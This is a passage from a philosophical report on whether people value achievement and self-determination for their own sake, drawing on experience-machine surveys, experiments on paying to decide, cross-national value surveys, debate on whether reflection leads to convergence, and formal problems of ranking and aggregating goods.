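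In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Weijers had offered Boris far more pleasure in the machine than outside it. Someone can believe reality has final value and still think enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He told them that in the machine their plans, relationships and achievements had felt real. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

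Rowland's survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist should think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

The freebie problem, as Weijers and Nicholls call it, is harder to answer. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality in Rowland's story, because they lose no pleasure by doing so and they might be wrong. They would accept a free lottery ticket for the same reason. A nearly convinced hedonist would therefore give the same answer as someone who cared deeply about reality. Rowland can again point to the explanations, since most of the people he asked said something about reality mattering in itself. But his result can't show how much pleasure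 they would give up for reality.

The same problem affects two other comparisons. Crisp imagined two lives that feel identical, one in which a person freely chooses her path, writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and one in which a machine supplies the experience of doing so. Eden Lin used a similar pair of lives and argued that status quo bias can't affect the comparison, because nobody is changing from one life to another. That is an advantage, but in both pairs the lives feel the same, so we can prefer the real one without giving up any pleasant experience. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real novelist contributes something to the world, so we may think her life morally better and mistake this for its being better for her.

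Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to rate two lives from one to ten according to how good each was for the person living it. One is a very happy life in a machine, and the other is a slightly happy life in reality. The real life therefore involves less happiness, and participants can rate the two lives equally. The design would still need changing to test whether people value achievement, because the real life would contain many other things that the machine life lacked.

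### Other people

Relationships seem to account for a large share of the refusals. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) gave people in the United States a scenario set in 2062 in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine. They would meet no real people there, only simulations, including improved versions of their favourite people. Of the 140 who answered, 42 per cent accepted. Among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again, 68 per cent accepted.

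The comparison shows that some people refuse the ordinary machine because of the people they would leave behind, so we can't count their refusals as evidence that they value achievement. It doesn't show that only the other 32 per cent cared about directing their lives or achieving things. Ruth might value her work enormously and still not want to do it in a world that everyone she loved had left.

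Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's choices. People who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about flourishing were more likely to refuse. One item asked whether they were competent and capable in the activities that mattered to them, but the answers didn't clearly predict either choice. Weijers describes this part of the study as fishing because he tested many traits without correcting for how many there were.

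Weijers (2019) takes the idea further in *There's No Place Like Home*. He imagines that every other human has gone, and you can either stay in your familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates the people you have lost. He expects you would choose the simulated people, and concludes that reality matters less than people do. He may be right about what most people would choose, but he was posing a thought experiment, not reporting data. We also can't infer much from a choice made in such loneliness about how someone would weigh her work against pleasure in an ordinary life.

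Fifteen years after his experiment, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals to status quo bias, and now also to risk aversion. He also discusses virtual environments such as Second Life, whose users find meaning and fulfilment in what they do there. This is a good reply to the view that life in a virtual world must be worthless. But people in Second Life know where they are, deal with other real people, and decide for themselves what to build, so they keep most of what a scripted machine would remove. They may find their lives there fulfilling because they can still make decisions and accomplish things.

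Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, rather like a heroin high, without simulating a life. Only 5.3 per cent thought this a good future that we should want to bring about. An extrapolation procedure would also have to consider what everyone should have, so Inglis's question is closer to its task than Nozick's, which is about one person's choice. But people may have answered on moral grounds, or found the idea boring or disgusting.

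### Inertia, fear and habit

Status quo bias probably explains some refusals of Nozick's machine, but it can't easily explain why half of De Brigard's students chose to leave a life they knew when they had been told nothing about the one outside. Weijers's last version was meant to neutralise the bias, and about 45 per cent still chose reality for Boris even though it would be much less enjoyable. Smith's explanation also competes with status quo bias, because a person who stays with her friends may be acting rationally.

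Some people refuse because they fear that the machine will break down, and some of Weijers's students gave reasons that showed they didn't trust it. His 2018 version told people to assume that machines always work perfectly, and 58 per cent still refused. Fear of malfunction is therefore unlikely to explain most refusals, but it may still influence some, since people can accept that flying is safe and still be afraid of it.

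People might also refuse years of bliss to avoid a few minutes of distress at plugging in. Nozick told his readers to disregard any such distress, but people put off going to the dentist even when they know it will spare them pain later. The versions about Boris should reduce this problem, because the student isn't the one who has to get into the machine.

The explanation from habit is the hardest to test. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for real things. On this view, Ruth wants real jobs, even when a fake one would feel just as good, because finishing real jobs has always given her pleasure. Rowland's experiment is slight evidence against this, since people chose reality for Boris even though it offered him no extra pleasure. But habits can outlast their rewards, as when a retired postman still wakes at five, so the result doesn't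 rule out Silverstein's explanation.

A better test would explain the habit to people and then ask whether they still wanted the real thing. If Ruth did, a hedonist could say that she was still pursuing pleasure unconsciously, but then it is hard to see what evidence he would accept against his view. A want that began as a means to pleasure may also no longer be one, as with wants that evolved as means.

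### Achieving and deciding

In most of these studies, people who choose reality keep their friends, true beliefs, choices and accomplishments, so their answers don't show which of these they wanted to keep.

Experiments on the experience machine give achievement some indirect support. If people cared only about their own experience, they couldn't care for its own sake whether they had really achieved something. Many people seem to care about something beyond experience, even when it means less pleasure, so they could value achievement in this way. But they would give the same answers if they wanted only real friends or true beliefs about the world.

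A survey could test achievement separately by describing two scientists with the same friends, freedom and knowledge. One solves a problem after years of work. The other seems to solve it, but a colleague has planted the answer among her notes, and she never finds out. The survey would have to make the second scientist happier to avoid the freebie problem. If people still thought the first had the better life, that would be fairly direct evidence that they value achievement, so long as both discoveries did the same amount of good.

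There is less evidence about self-determination, and it is harder to interpret. Entering the machine doesn't show that someone places no value on self-determination, because a person who understands the machine and decides to enter is directing her own life, though perhaps for the last time. A person who refuses may want to go on directing her life, or may just want to see her children. Only one experimental change, Weijers's change of wording, bears directly on self-determination, and it had little visible effect.

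The puppet master would make a better experiment. We could describe two people with equally good work, friendships and beliefs about the world, one of whom has a hidden adviser who adjusts her thinking whenever she has an important decision to make. The person with the adviser would have to be the happier of the two. Her false belief that she makes her own decisions complicates the comparison. We could remove that belief by telling her about the adviser and supposing that she doesn't mind, but then some people would say that she has made the arrangement her own by accepting it.

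### Time to think

Even a well-designed survey would only record what people say after a few minutes. Weijers handed out his sheets at the beginning or end of lectures. In his earlier article, he argues that judgements about thought experiments depend partly on quick, unconscious comparisons with past experience, and that people can't inspect these comparisons. Sharon Hewitt similarly argued in 2009 that such judgements don't automatically track final value.

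Smith objected that people answering a questionnaire aren't in the state of mind of someone who faces the choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be an advantage, because respondents can judge more calmly. Calm helps somewhat, but they also need information and time. An hour in a machine might change their minds, and so might a year of trying to run a business.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to be enough to make people's responses to the experience machine reliable. Guido Löhr tested philosophers and laypeople on several versions of the thought experiment in 2018. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople misimagined the case in some way, for instance by worrying that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions, and were only slightly more consistent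 than the laypeople.

Warning people about a bias may not be enough either. Weijers mentions that social psychologists who are well aware of the tendency to overrate oneself still rate themselves as more moral than average. Idealised reflection is supposed to remove such errors, but an experimenter can only approximate it. One way would be to give the same person both Nozick's question and De Brigard's, point out any mismatch and let her think about it for a week. If she had refused both to enter the machine and to leave it, she might decide that she had been clinging to what was familiar, or equally that in both cases she had wanted to finish what she had started. Weijers's students each read only one version, so none of them had a mismatch to think about.

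## Psychological experiments and cross-national value surveys

Psychologists have found that people will pay to make a decision themselves, and survey researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people how much freedom and success matter to them. Few of these people thought for long before answering, so their answers are not extrapolated volitions. But an extrapolation has to start from what people want now, and a few of these studies are designed to distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means.

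### Paying to decide

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, had 50 people guess which of two coloured shapes would win. In some rounds a right guess earned £10 and a wrong one earned nothing. In others a wrong guess lost £10 and a right one lost nothing. The winning shapes followed no rule, though participants looked for one. Participants guessed right half the time, so they could expect £5 from each round with money to win.

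After 120 rounds, participants could hand each guess to an adviser, a computer program whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. The adviser offered the higher expected payoff in half of the new rounds, but participants used it in only 29 per cent. They kept nearly half of the guesses they should have handed over, and handed over about 5 per cent of those they should have kept. In the winning rounds, the adviser had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was equally likely to use it or to guess, which suggests that participants would give up £3.15 to make the guess themselves.

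Some of this was overconfidence, since participants believed they guessed right 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for each participant's beliefs, the researchers put the control premium at £2.50 in the winning rounds and £3.53 in the losing ones. These averages are about 0.8 and 0.5 of the standard deviation between participants, so the effect is substantial but varied a great deal from person to person. The actual stakes were smaller than these amounts suggest, because each participant was paid the average of ten randomly chosen rounds on top of a £7 fee. Keeping control too often cost a typical participant about 70p in all.

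Whether participants knew what they were giving up matters for the endorsement test. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think they did, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were right on average. But many individual estimates could still have been wrong. The correlation between a participant's estimate and how well she had actually delegated, judged by her own beliefs about her skill, was only 0.27 in the winning rounds and 0.38 in the losing ones.

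Participants may also have distrusted a computer program, or found it more uncertain than their own guesses. Distrust of computers is a less likely explanation given an earlier experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in which participants bet either on themselves or on a human partner to answer a quiz question. Given what they believed about both, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. Pride could also explain this result, because a person who bets on herself wins through her own knowledge. Guessing shapes separates self-determination from achievement better, since nobody can be good at it.

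Fehr and colleagues also found that people playing a boss kept decisions they would have profited from delegating. Their main explanation is that people hate being overruled. Someone could hate being overruled without much wanting to decide things when nobody can overrule her.

The size of the premium matters as much as its existence. A perfect adviser who charged nothing would be worth £10 a round, £5 more than guessing. The average participant would give up less than £5 to keep control, so most would presumably let the adviser guess for them. People can therefore value control for its own sake and still give it up as the alternatives improve.

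People also give up control for other reasons. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* cites evidence that people value choice and equal evidence that they often find it undesirable, and notes that they routinely give up some of it to employers and governments in exchange for security. Such a trade can itself be an exercise of self-determination, as when a novice vows obedience, but it shows that people don't rank control above everything else.

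The best-known experiment on unwanted choice has held up less well. Iyengar and Lepper reported in 2000 that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24. In 2010, Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on too much choice and found an average effect close to zero, although individual results varied widely. So we can't assume people would be glad to have fewer options.

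### Working for it

People usually avoid effort if they can get the same thing without it. Michael Inzlicht and two colleagues called their 2018 review *The Effort Paradox* because people also sometimes seek out hard work or value something more for having worked for it.

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people assemble plain IKEA storage boxes. The builders bid 63 per cent more for their boxes than other people bid for identical ready-made ones. The extra value disappeared if they didn't finish building or had to take apart what they had built. This looks like a taste for achievement, since effort without a result added no value. But in another of the experiments, people who folded clumsy origami valued it almost as highly as an expert's and expected others to agree. They had apparently misjudged their origami, and full information would correct that. We could conclude that they valued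 having made something only if they admitted that the expert's origami was better and still preferred their own.

Older experiments on choice have a related flaw. They seemed to show that people like an object more after choosing it, but Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that the usual design would give this result even if choosing did not change their preferences. Someone who rates two prints equally and then picks one probably liked it slightly more all along, and her next rating is likely to reflect this. Sharot and colleagues later tried to avoid the problem by having people choose without seeing the options.

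People can also be taught to prefer effort. Clay and colleagues (2022) rewarded some people for how hard they tried at a task, and these people later chose harder arithmetic problems when there was no reward. Silverstein suggested that pleasure might shape our desire for real things in much the same way. The experiment supports him insofar as it shows that a preference can outlast the reward that produced it. It doesn't show whether people would keep the preference once they knew where it came from, because the researchers didn't ask them.

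### Needs and wants

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation* (Bennett and Mekler, 2024) describes them as autonomy, the need to regulate one's own experiences and actions; competence, the need to feel effective; and relatedness, the need to feel connected to other people. According to the theory, people in any culture do badly when these needs go unmet.

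The first two needs, autonomy and competence, sound like self-determination and achievement but differ from both. In this theory, a person acts autonomously if she acts willingly, so someone who gladly follows orders can have plenty of autonomy. Hill's deferential wife, for example, might score very well on it. Researchers usually measure competence as a feeling of being effective, which an experience machine could supply without any real result.

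Chen and colleagues (2015) tested self-determination theory on about a thousand young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who reported more satisfaction of each need also reported greater well-being. Other evidence seems to show a cultural difference. When Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave children anagrams to solve, Anglo-American children worked hardest at puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest when told that their mothers had chosen the puzzles. Defenders of the theory can reply that these children accepted their mothers' choices willingly, and so acted autonomously in the theory's sense. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it implies that the need for autonomy isn't a need to make one's own decisions.

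Even a universal need might not be something people want for its own sake. A sailor needs vitamin C whether or not he has heard of it, and if he has, he wants it only to avoid scurvy. Chen and colleagues found that people who said they didn't much want the needs satisfied benefited from their satisfaction about as much as those who did. If autonomy is good for people who don't want it, we can't infer from its benefits who wants it. A hedonist can accept all these results and still value autonomy only as a source of pleasure.

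The theory's term "intrinsic motivation" adds to the confusion. It means that a person finds the activity itself interesting or enjoyable, but she might still wish she didn't do it. Bennett and Mekler surveyed 497 people about technologies they used regularly and sorted their motives into five patterns. People with one of these patterns were drawn to the activity itself but had little sense of intending to do it, and they described their use as compulsive and unhealthy. These people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. On the other hand, a man who runs only for his health may do so wholeheartedly, and psychologists working with this theory count his motive as both extrinsic and autonomous.

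### Choosing between goods

Economists have asked people whether they would choose what they think would make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put such questions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. In one question, the choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. Respondents said which job they would take and which they thought would give them a happier life.

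The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time across all scenarios. When they differed, other predictions helped to explain the choice, especially predictions about the person's sense of purpose, control over her life, family's happiness and social status. The answers agreed least in scenarios that resembled what students regarded as important decisions in their lives. This is some evidence that people want control for more than the happiness they expect from it. But the happiness predictions relied on ordinary survey questions, and a hedonist could say that these measure a lifetime's pleasure badly.

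The same research group, with one change of members, then tried to weight the items on a much longer list. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) collected 136 aspects of a good life from philosophy, psychology and economics. Its main analysis used 4,608 Americans, who were more likely than average to be white, married and college-educated. Each scenario offered two options that would differ in two to six respects for four years. For instance, one might bring slightly better health and the other much more freedom. Respondents had to assume that everything else was equal, which makes this a large-scale version of Hooker's comparison between two lives.

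Some scenarios concerned the respondent's own life, and others were votes on a policy that would affect everyone in the country. The coefficients below show how far each aspect moved the average choice. A coefficient of 0.32 means that switching the aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other moved the choice by 32 per cent of the scale. Ranks are out of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of scenario.

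| Aspect | Own life | Policy vote |
|---|---|---|
| Having many options and the freedom to choose among them | 0.32 (9th) | 0.35 (1st) |
| Feeling of independence and self-sufficiency | 0.29 (15th) | 0.23 (25th) |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.27 (28th) | 0.24 (20th) |
| Success at accomplishing one's goals | 0.23 (56th) | 0.21 (36th) |
| Sense of achievement and excellence | 0.21 (66th) | 0.16 (65th) |
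| Amount of pleasure | 0.20 (73rd) | 0.19 (43rd) |
| Enjoyment of winning, competing and facing challenges | 0.04 (108th) | 0.02 (104th) |

Freedom to choose scored very high, although a family's overall well-being scored much higher in the personal scenarios, at 0.46. Achievement scored moderately, but no lower than pleasure. The standard errors in the personal scenarios were about 0.017, so the small gaps between achievement, pleasure and success at one's goals are weak evidence of real differences.

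We can't read a weight for achievement off this list. A "sense of achievement" is a feeling, and someone who wanted real achievements might not care much about the feeling alone. Success at accomplishing goals is closer to a real result, but the goals could be easy ones. The same people gave a weight of 0.29 to the sense of making a difference and improving the world, and many achievements do both. I doubt that a better label would fix this, because people mean so many things by "achievement".

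The task also asked about extra amounts, not total value. Respondents who already had a good deal of freedom still wanted more, which is informative, but a low weight on extra achievement could mean that people felt they had enough. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) found that current circumstances affect even basic trade-offs. When 4,000 people in Britain and the United States were asked to choose between happy lives and healthy ones, happier people were more likely to pick the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy lives. If something similar is true of achievement, retired surgeons and people who have never had a job they cared about might weigh it very differently, and we could not learn from a survey whose judgement to prefer.

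Social status produced the oddest result. In the earlier study, it helped explain which options people chose. In the later one, its coefficient was slightly negative, as if people preferred less of it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents were reporting what they wished they wanted, or leaving out wants they were ashamed of. If so, their answers were already slightly idealised. That might bring the answers closer to what a better-informed person would want, or it might only bring them closer to what is socially respectable to say.

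### Success and freedom in different countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who designed the most widely used international survey of values, sorts values into ten types. By their names, two of these, self-direction and achievement, seem to match the values in this report. Self-direction covers independent thought and action, including choosing, creating and exploring. Achievement, however, means personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards. People who score highly on it typically want to be very successful and to have others admire what they do.

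Achievement in Schwartz's sense is socially recognised success, which can differ from achievement in the sense used so far. The woman who wants to build her own leaking house could score near zero on Schwartz's achievement scale, and her plan might count as self-direction because she wants to create something. A celebrity who is famous for little could want Schwartz's kind of achievement more than she does. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared samples from more than 50 countries and found that people generally ranked self-direction near the top and achievement in the middle. The high ranking of self-direction is good evidence that people in many places value independence, but the ranking of achievement is only very weak evidence of whether they want to do difficult things well.

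Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in over a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and sex. Its researchers describe a shift from "survival" to "self-expression" values as societies grow richer. Christian Welzel calls a closely related group of values "emancipative" because they put the individual's freedom above obedience to the group. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that emancipative values rose over the survey's first five waves, which ended in 2008, and kept rising in the sixth, from 2011 to 2014.

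Countries' values can grow further apart even as the overall average rises. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed 406,185 responses from the 76 countries that had taken part more than once, and measured how widely countries' average answers to 40 questions varied in each wave. The spread grew for 27 questions, and it grew most for those about emancipative values. For the acceptability of homosexuality, it rose by 141 per cent. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

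The overall divergence between countries was modest and happened mostly in the earlier survey waves, and countries in the same region grew more alike. Much of the gap opened because Western countries changed, while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same rather than moving away from freedom.

These questions are also mostly about what other people may do. A man can insist on choosing his own job and wife and still think his neighbour shouldn't divorce or children should obey. This may be why self-direction ranks highly in so many countries even though they disagree about emancipative values. An extrapolation procedure would have to treat "I want to run my life" and "I want everyone to run their own lives" as separate wants. People seem to agree more about the first.

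### Asking people to think again

The respondents in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* answered 30 scenarios and a questionnaire, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under eight minutes. Someone who took just over eight minutes would have spent about 16 seconds on each scenario. Including the fastest respondents made the results noisier but didn't change the general pattern. This suggests that careless answers didn't produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that respondents thought carefully about the scenarios.

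Maio and Olson (1998) came closer to testing reflection. They suspected that people hold many values as truisms, which they accept without having worked out why. In their experiments, students who wrote down their reasons for holding certain values then changed their ratings of those values. The effect disappeared when the researchers first gave students arguments supporting the values. A firm answer to a survey may therefore have few reasons behind it. The results also support the worry that the order in which a person meets arguments affects her conclusions. They don't show that the students' second ratings were better than their first.

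Deliberative polls, pioneered by the political scientist James Fishkin, allow more time for reflection. A random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. The polls usually concern policies such as energy or immigration, where new facts can change a person's view of the means without changing her ends. A weekend poll on control and achievement would need a different sort of briefing. Participants might hear from people who had handed over control of a large part of their lives and people who had refused to, and learn how both groups felt about their choice ten years later.

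Until somebody does this, present preferences support only limited conclusions. Experimenters can correct one mistake at a time, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did when they adjusted for overconfidence, and check whether any of the desire for control remains. Some of the control premium remained after their correction, so the desire has passed one small part of the endorsement test. If the premium had disappeared, we would have had good reason to think that informed people wouldn't pay it. The experiment gives no information about mistakes nobody has thought to correct, or about what people would want after experiences they have never had.

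### Would reflection bring people together?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, argues that present agreement about autonomy is a weak guide to what people would think after thinking longer. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good partly because these things are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may break down as people come to have as much of them as they can use, and as technology lets people aim more precisely at what they ultimately value.

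A hedonist, for example, might now want Ruth to choose her own work only because, as Mill argued, she knows best what she enjoys. Once a machine could predict this better than she could, his ideal life for her might be constant bliss, with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences would find that life badly lacking, even though the two had agreed about everything when the practical question was how to find her a better job.

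Forethought adds that people may agree partly because they have done so little moral thinking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. The essay models reflection as two independent random walks on a plane, where the expected distance between the walkers grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would therefore put them ten times as far apart on average.

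The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in any particular direction. If each step also took them a fixed fraction of the way back towards a common point, the expected distance between them would level off. Good arguments or a shared human nature might exert such a pull. The random walk shows what divergence would look like without one, but it isn't evidence that no such pull exists.

Many moral disagreements depend on factual ones, which is one reason to expect convergence. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information would bring them together. Other disagreements depend on errors of reasoning that people would recognise if somebody pointed them out. The philosopher Michael Huemer went further in a 2016 paper, arguing that societies have moved towards liberal values over many centuries and that the best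 explanation is that people have gradually recognised moral truths. Michael Smith also expects fully rational people to converge. If they are right, longer reflection should strengthen support for letting people run their own lives.

Forethought offers other explanations of the trend. It may be a single historical process that could have gone differently, for example if China had industrialised first. Industrial societies may favour liberal values because these help their economies, in which case the trend could end once human labour no longer matters economically. Or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war. The essay's example of conformity is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so people can come to sincerely hold a belief that their group first adopted under pressure.

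The World Values Survey doesn't settle this dispute. Countries' values have grown further apart over forty years, which is evidence against the idea that every country is steadily approaching the same liberal values. But Huemer's trend covers centuries, and countries might be moving in the same direction at different speeds. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes tend to hold similar values. That fits the economic explanation fairly well, though a defender of convergence could answer that wealth gives people the schooling and security they need to think clearly.

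The experiments on control better test the claim that people agree on autonomy only because it is useful. Participants gave up money to make guesses that did not benefit them, and respondents in the trade-off survey favoured freedom of choice even when told to assume that all else was equal. Both results suggest that many people want some control for its own sake. Forethought can accept this, since it claims only that much of the agreement is instrumental. People also give up more by keeping control as advisers improve, so their behaviour might diverge even if their values didn't.

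The essay sets a very demanding standard for agreement, so it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. To reach one, people would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and they would have to be motivated to act on the answer. I think MacAskill and Moorhouse make a good case that reflection alone wouldn't produce agreement that exact. But people could disagree about all of this and still agree that nobody should choose Ruth's job for her. Whether self-determination passes the agreement test depends on which of these questions a procedure has to settle.

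Forethought also doubts that people would follow their reflective selves. Many would find such a self alien, and a brief summary of its reasoning might persuade them no more than a lecture on online privacy would persuade a Sumerian priest. This is another reason to ask the actual Ruth before acting on her idealised self's conclusions.

People who still disagreed after reflection might be able to strike a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people turn the Milky Way into a utopia we would recognise, while a smaller group, who want as much total well-being as possible, take every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. Someone who wanted only to run her own life could happily accept this, but if she thought everyone should run their own lives, she would want to know who was making the decisions in the other galaxies.

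## Formal results on combining these goods within and between people

People can strike a deal only if each of them can rank the options. Where no deal is possible, a plan that affects them all has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Aggregation means combining several goods, or several people's wants, into one ranking of outcomes. Economists and philosophers have proved surprising results about when this is possible, and difficulties arise even for a single person combining several goods.

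### Two jobs that Ruth can't rank

Suppose Ruth has two options. She can start her kitchen firm, where the work would be ordinary but she would make every decision. Or she can restore the carved stalls of a cathedral, which would be the finest work of her life, but an architect would decide every detail. After months of thought, she believes that neither job is better.

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Raz gave the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses what she calls the small improvement argument, which in Ruth's case has three premises:

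1. Neither the firm nor the cathedral job is better than the other.
2. The cathedral job with an extra £500 a year is better than the cathedral job without it.
3. The cathedral job with the extra £500 still isn't better than the firm.

If the two jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so adding £500 to one would make it the better job. It doesn't, so they aren't equally good.

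Perhaps Ruth lacks some fact that would show one job to be better. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and the two jobs are a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish incommensurability from this sort of vagueness. Chang thinks such options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains her view with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But we can imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step up the line can't make comparison impossible. If so, we can compare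 Mozart with Michelangelo too.

These explanations have different implications for idealised reflection. If Ruth only lacks facts, more information would complete her ranking. But Parfit thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even "if we knew the full facts". If Ruth's comparison is one of these, an extrapolation procedure couldn't represent her ranking by giving each job a score, because the scores would make either one job better or both equally good.

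Ruth can still choose sensibly by taking any option that isn't worse than another. But after choosing the firm, she could swap it for the cathedral job at slightly lower pay, since that isn't worse than the firm. She could then swap back to the firm with a draughtier workshop, and finally pay to have the original workshop. Every swap follows the rule, yet she ends up where she started with less money. John Broome answers that she may change her mind, but must then disown her earlier choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang argued in 2013 that when two jobs are on a par, Ruth can commit herself to one, and that doing so gives her a new reason to stay with it.

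If Chang is right, a complete ranking might leave Ruth with less to decide. A procedure that broke the tie would replace her own choice on a question that the facts don't settle.

Caspar Hare showed in 2010 that incomplete rankings also make choices between gambles puzzling. Suppose a coin will decide Ruth's job. Under the first plan, heads gives her the cathedral and tails the firm, each with a £500 bonus. Under the second, heads gives her the firm and tails the cathedral, without the bonus. Hare recommends the first plan, which offers the same chance of each job and £500 more. Yet however the coin lands, what she gets under the first plan isn't better than what she would have got under the second. A procedure that favoured a plan only when it was sure to turn out better would therefore not favour the first.

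### Scoring the result and the effort separately

An additive index scores each part of a life separately and adds up the scores. It requires the parts to be independent, meaning that the gain from improving one is the same whatever the others are like.

Achievement violates this condition. Suppose that a house is worth 10 to the woman as an achievement if she builds it herself and 0 if a contractor provides it, though it shelters her equally well either way. Suppose too that building competently for three years and then losing the house to a landslip is worth 4.

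| | House stands | No house |
|---|---|---|
| She did the work | 10 | 4 |
| She did no work | 0 | 0 |

An index that scores the house and the work separately can't reproduce these four numbers. The house makes no difference in the bottom row, so having a house and having none would need the same score, but it adds 6 in the top row, so they would also need different scores. Changing the units doesn't help, because the two bottom numbers would still be equal and the two top ones unequal.

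A perfectionist could avoid the problem by replacing the 4 with a 10, on the view that a competent and strenuous failure has everything valuable about an achievement. The index would then give 10 for the work and nothing for the house, and the sums would be correct, but it would no longer matter to her achievement whether the house stood.

We can still add achievement to other goods by scoring the earned house as a single item. If any sound house is worth 6 as shelter, the one she builds is worth 16 and the contractor's is worth 6. But then we have to know who built which house. Suppose that in one village, ten people build houses that stand, and ten others do nothing and have no house. In a second village, ten people work just as hard on houses that collapse, and a contractor gives houses to ten others. Both villages have ten houses and ten hard workers, but by the numbers in the table,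 the first has 100 points of achievement and the second has 40. A procedure that counted only houses and hours of work would rate the villages equally, so achievement would fail the representation test.

It is less clear whether self-determination can be scored separately. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, contrasts the view that autonomy is one good among others with Kymlicka's view that a person's life goes better only if she leads it from the inside, by her own beliefs about value. On Kymlicka's view, autonomy is more like a multiplier, because the rest of a life contributes nothing without it. Mathison thinks this is too strong. A patient whose doctor treats him without asking still benefits from getting well, and an athlete who plays only for money still gains something by breaking a record.

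The patient is a good counterexample. The athlete is less convincing, because someone who decides to play for money is directing his own life. An intermediate view is that self-determination matters more to the value of some goods than of others. Recovering from pneumonia is good for a person whoever chose the treatment, but a marriage might be worth much less to her if someone else chose her husband. If so, an index could add self-determination to health but not to marriage.

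### Below zero

Pain is worse than the absence of pleasure, so pleasure has a negative counterpart. It isn't obvious whether self-determination and achievement have one. If we add up scores for a fixed group of people, where we put zero doesn't affect comparisons, since moving it changes every total by the same amount. The position of zero does matter if one good multiplies another, if the number of people varies, or if we want to know whether a life is worth living.

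Mathison imagines a scale of autonomy from 0, for someone wholly under another's control, to 100. The value of autonomy could also run from 0 to 100, or it could run from –100 to 0 or from –50 to 50. He favours the first range, on which a person without autonomy lacks something good but doesn't suffer anything bad. The hero of the film *The Truman Show* lives happily in a town where everyone is deceiving him, and Mathison judges that his life is still well worth living. He admits that this doesn't settle the question, because Truman's happiness could outweigh a real evil. He also has no argument against someone who thinks losing autonomy is mildly bad. He suspects that people who think it is very bad are considering how badly others have wronged Truman rather than how well his life goes.

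Achievement more plausibly has a negative side. Mathison concludes that failure requires an attempt, at least outside morality, and that some failures are bad in themselves. Most of us have never climbed Everest, but we haven't failed to, because we haven't tried. The worst kind of failure is what he calls bungling, which is failing at something one could easily have done. A professional chef who tries to make toast by sticking a knife into an electric socket has bungled, but a small child who burns the toast has not.

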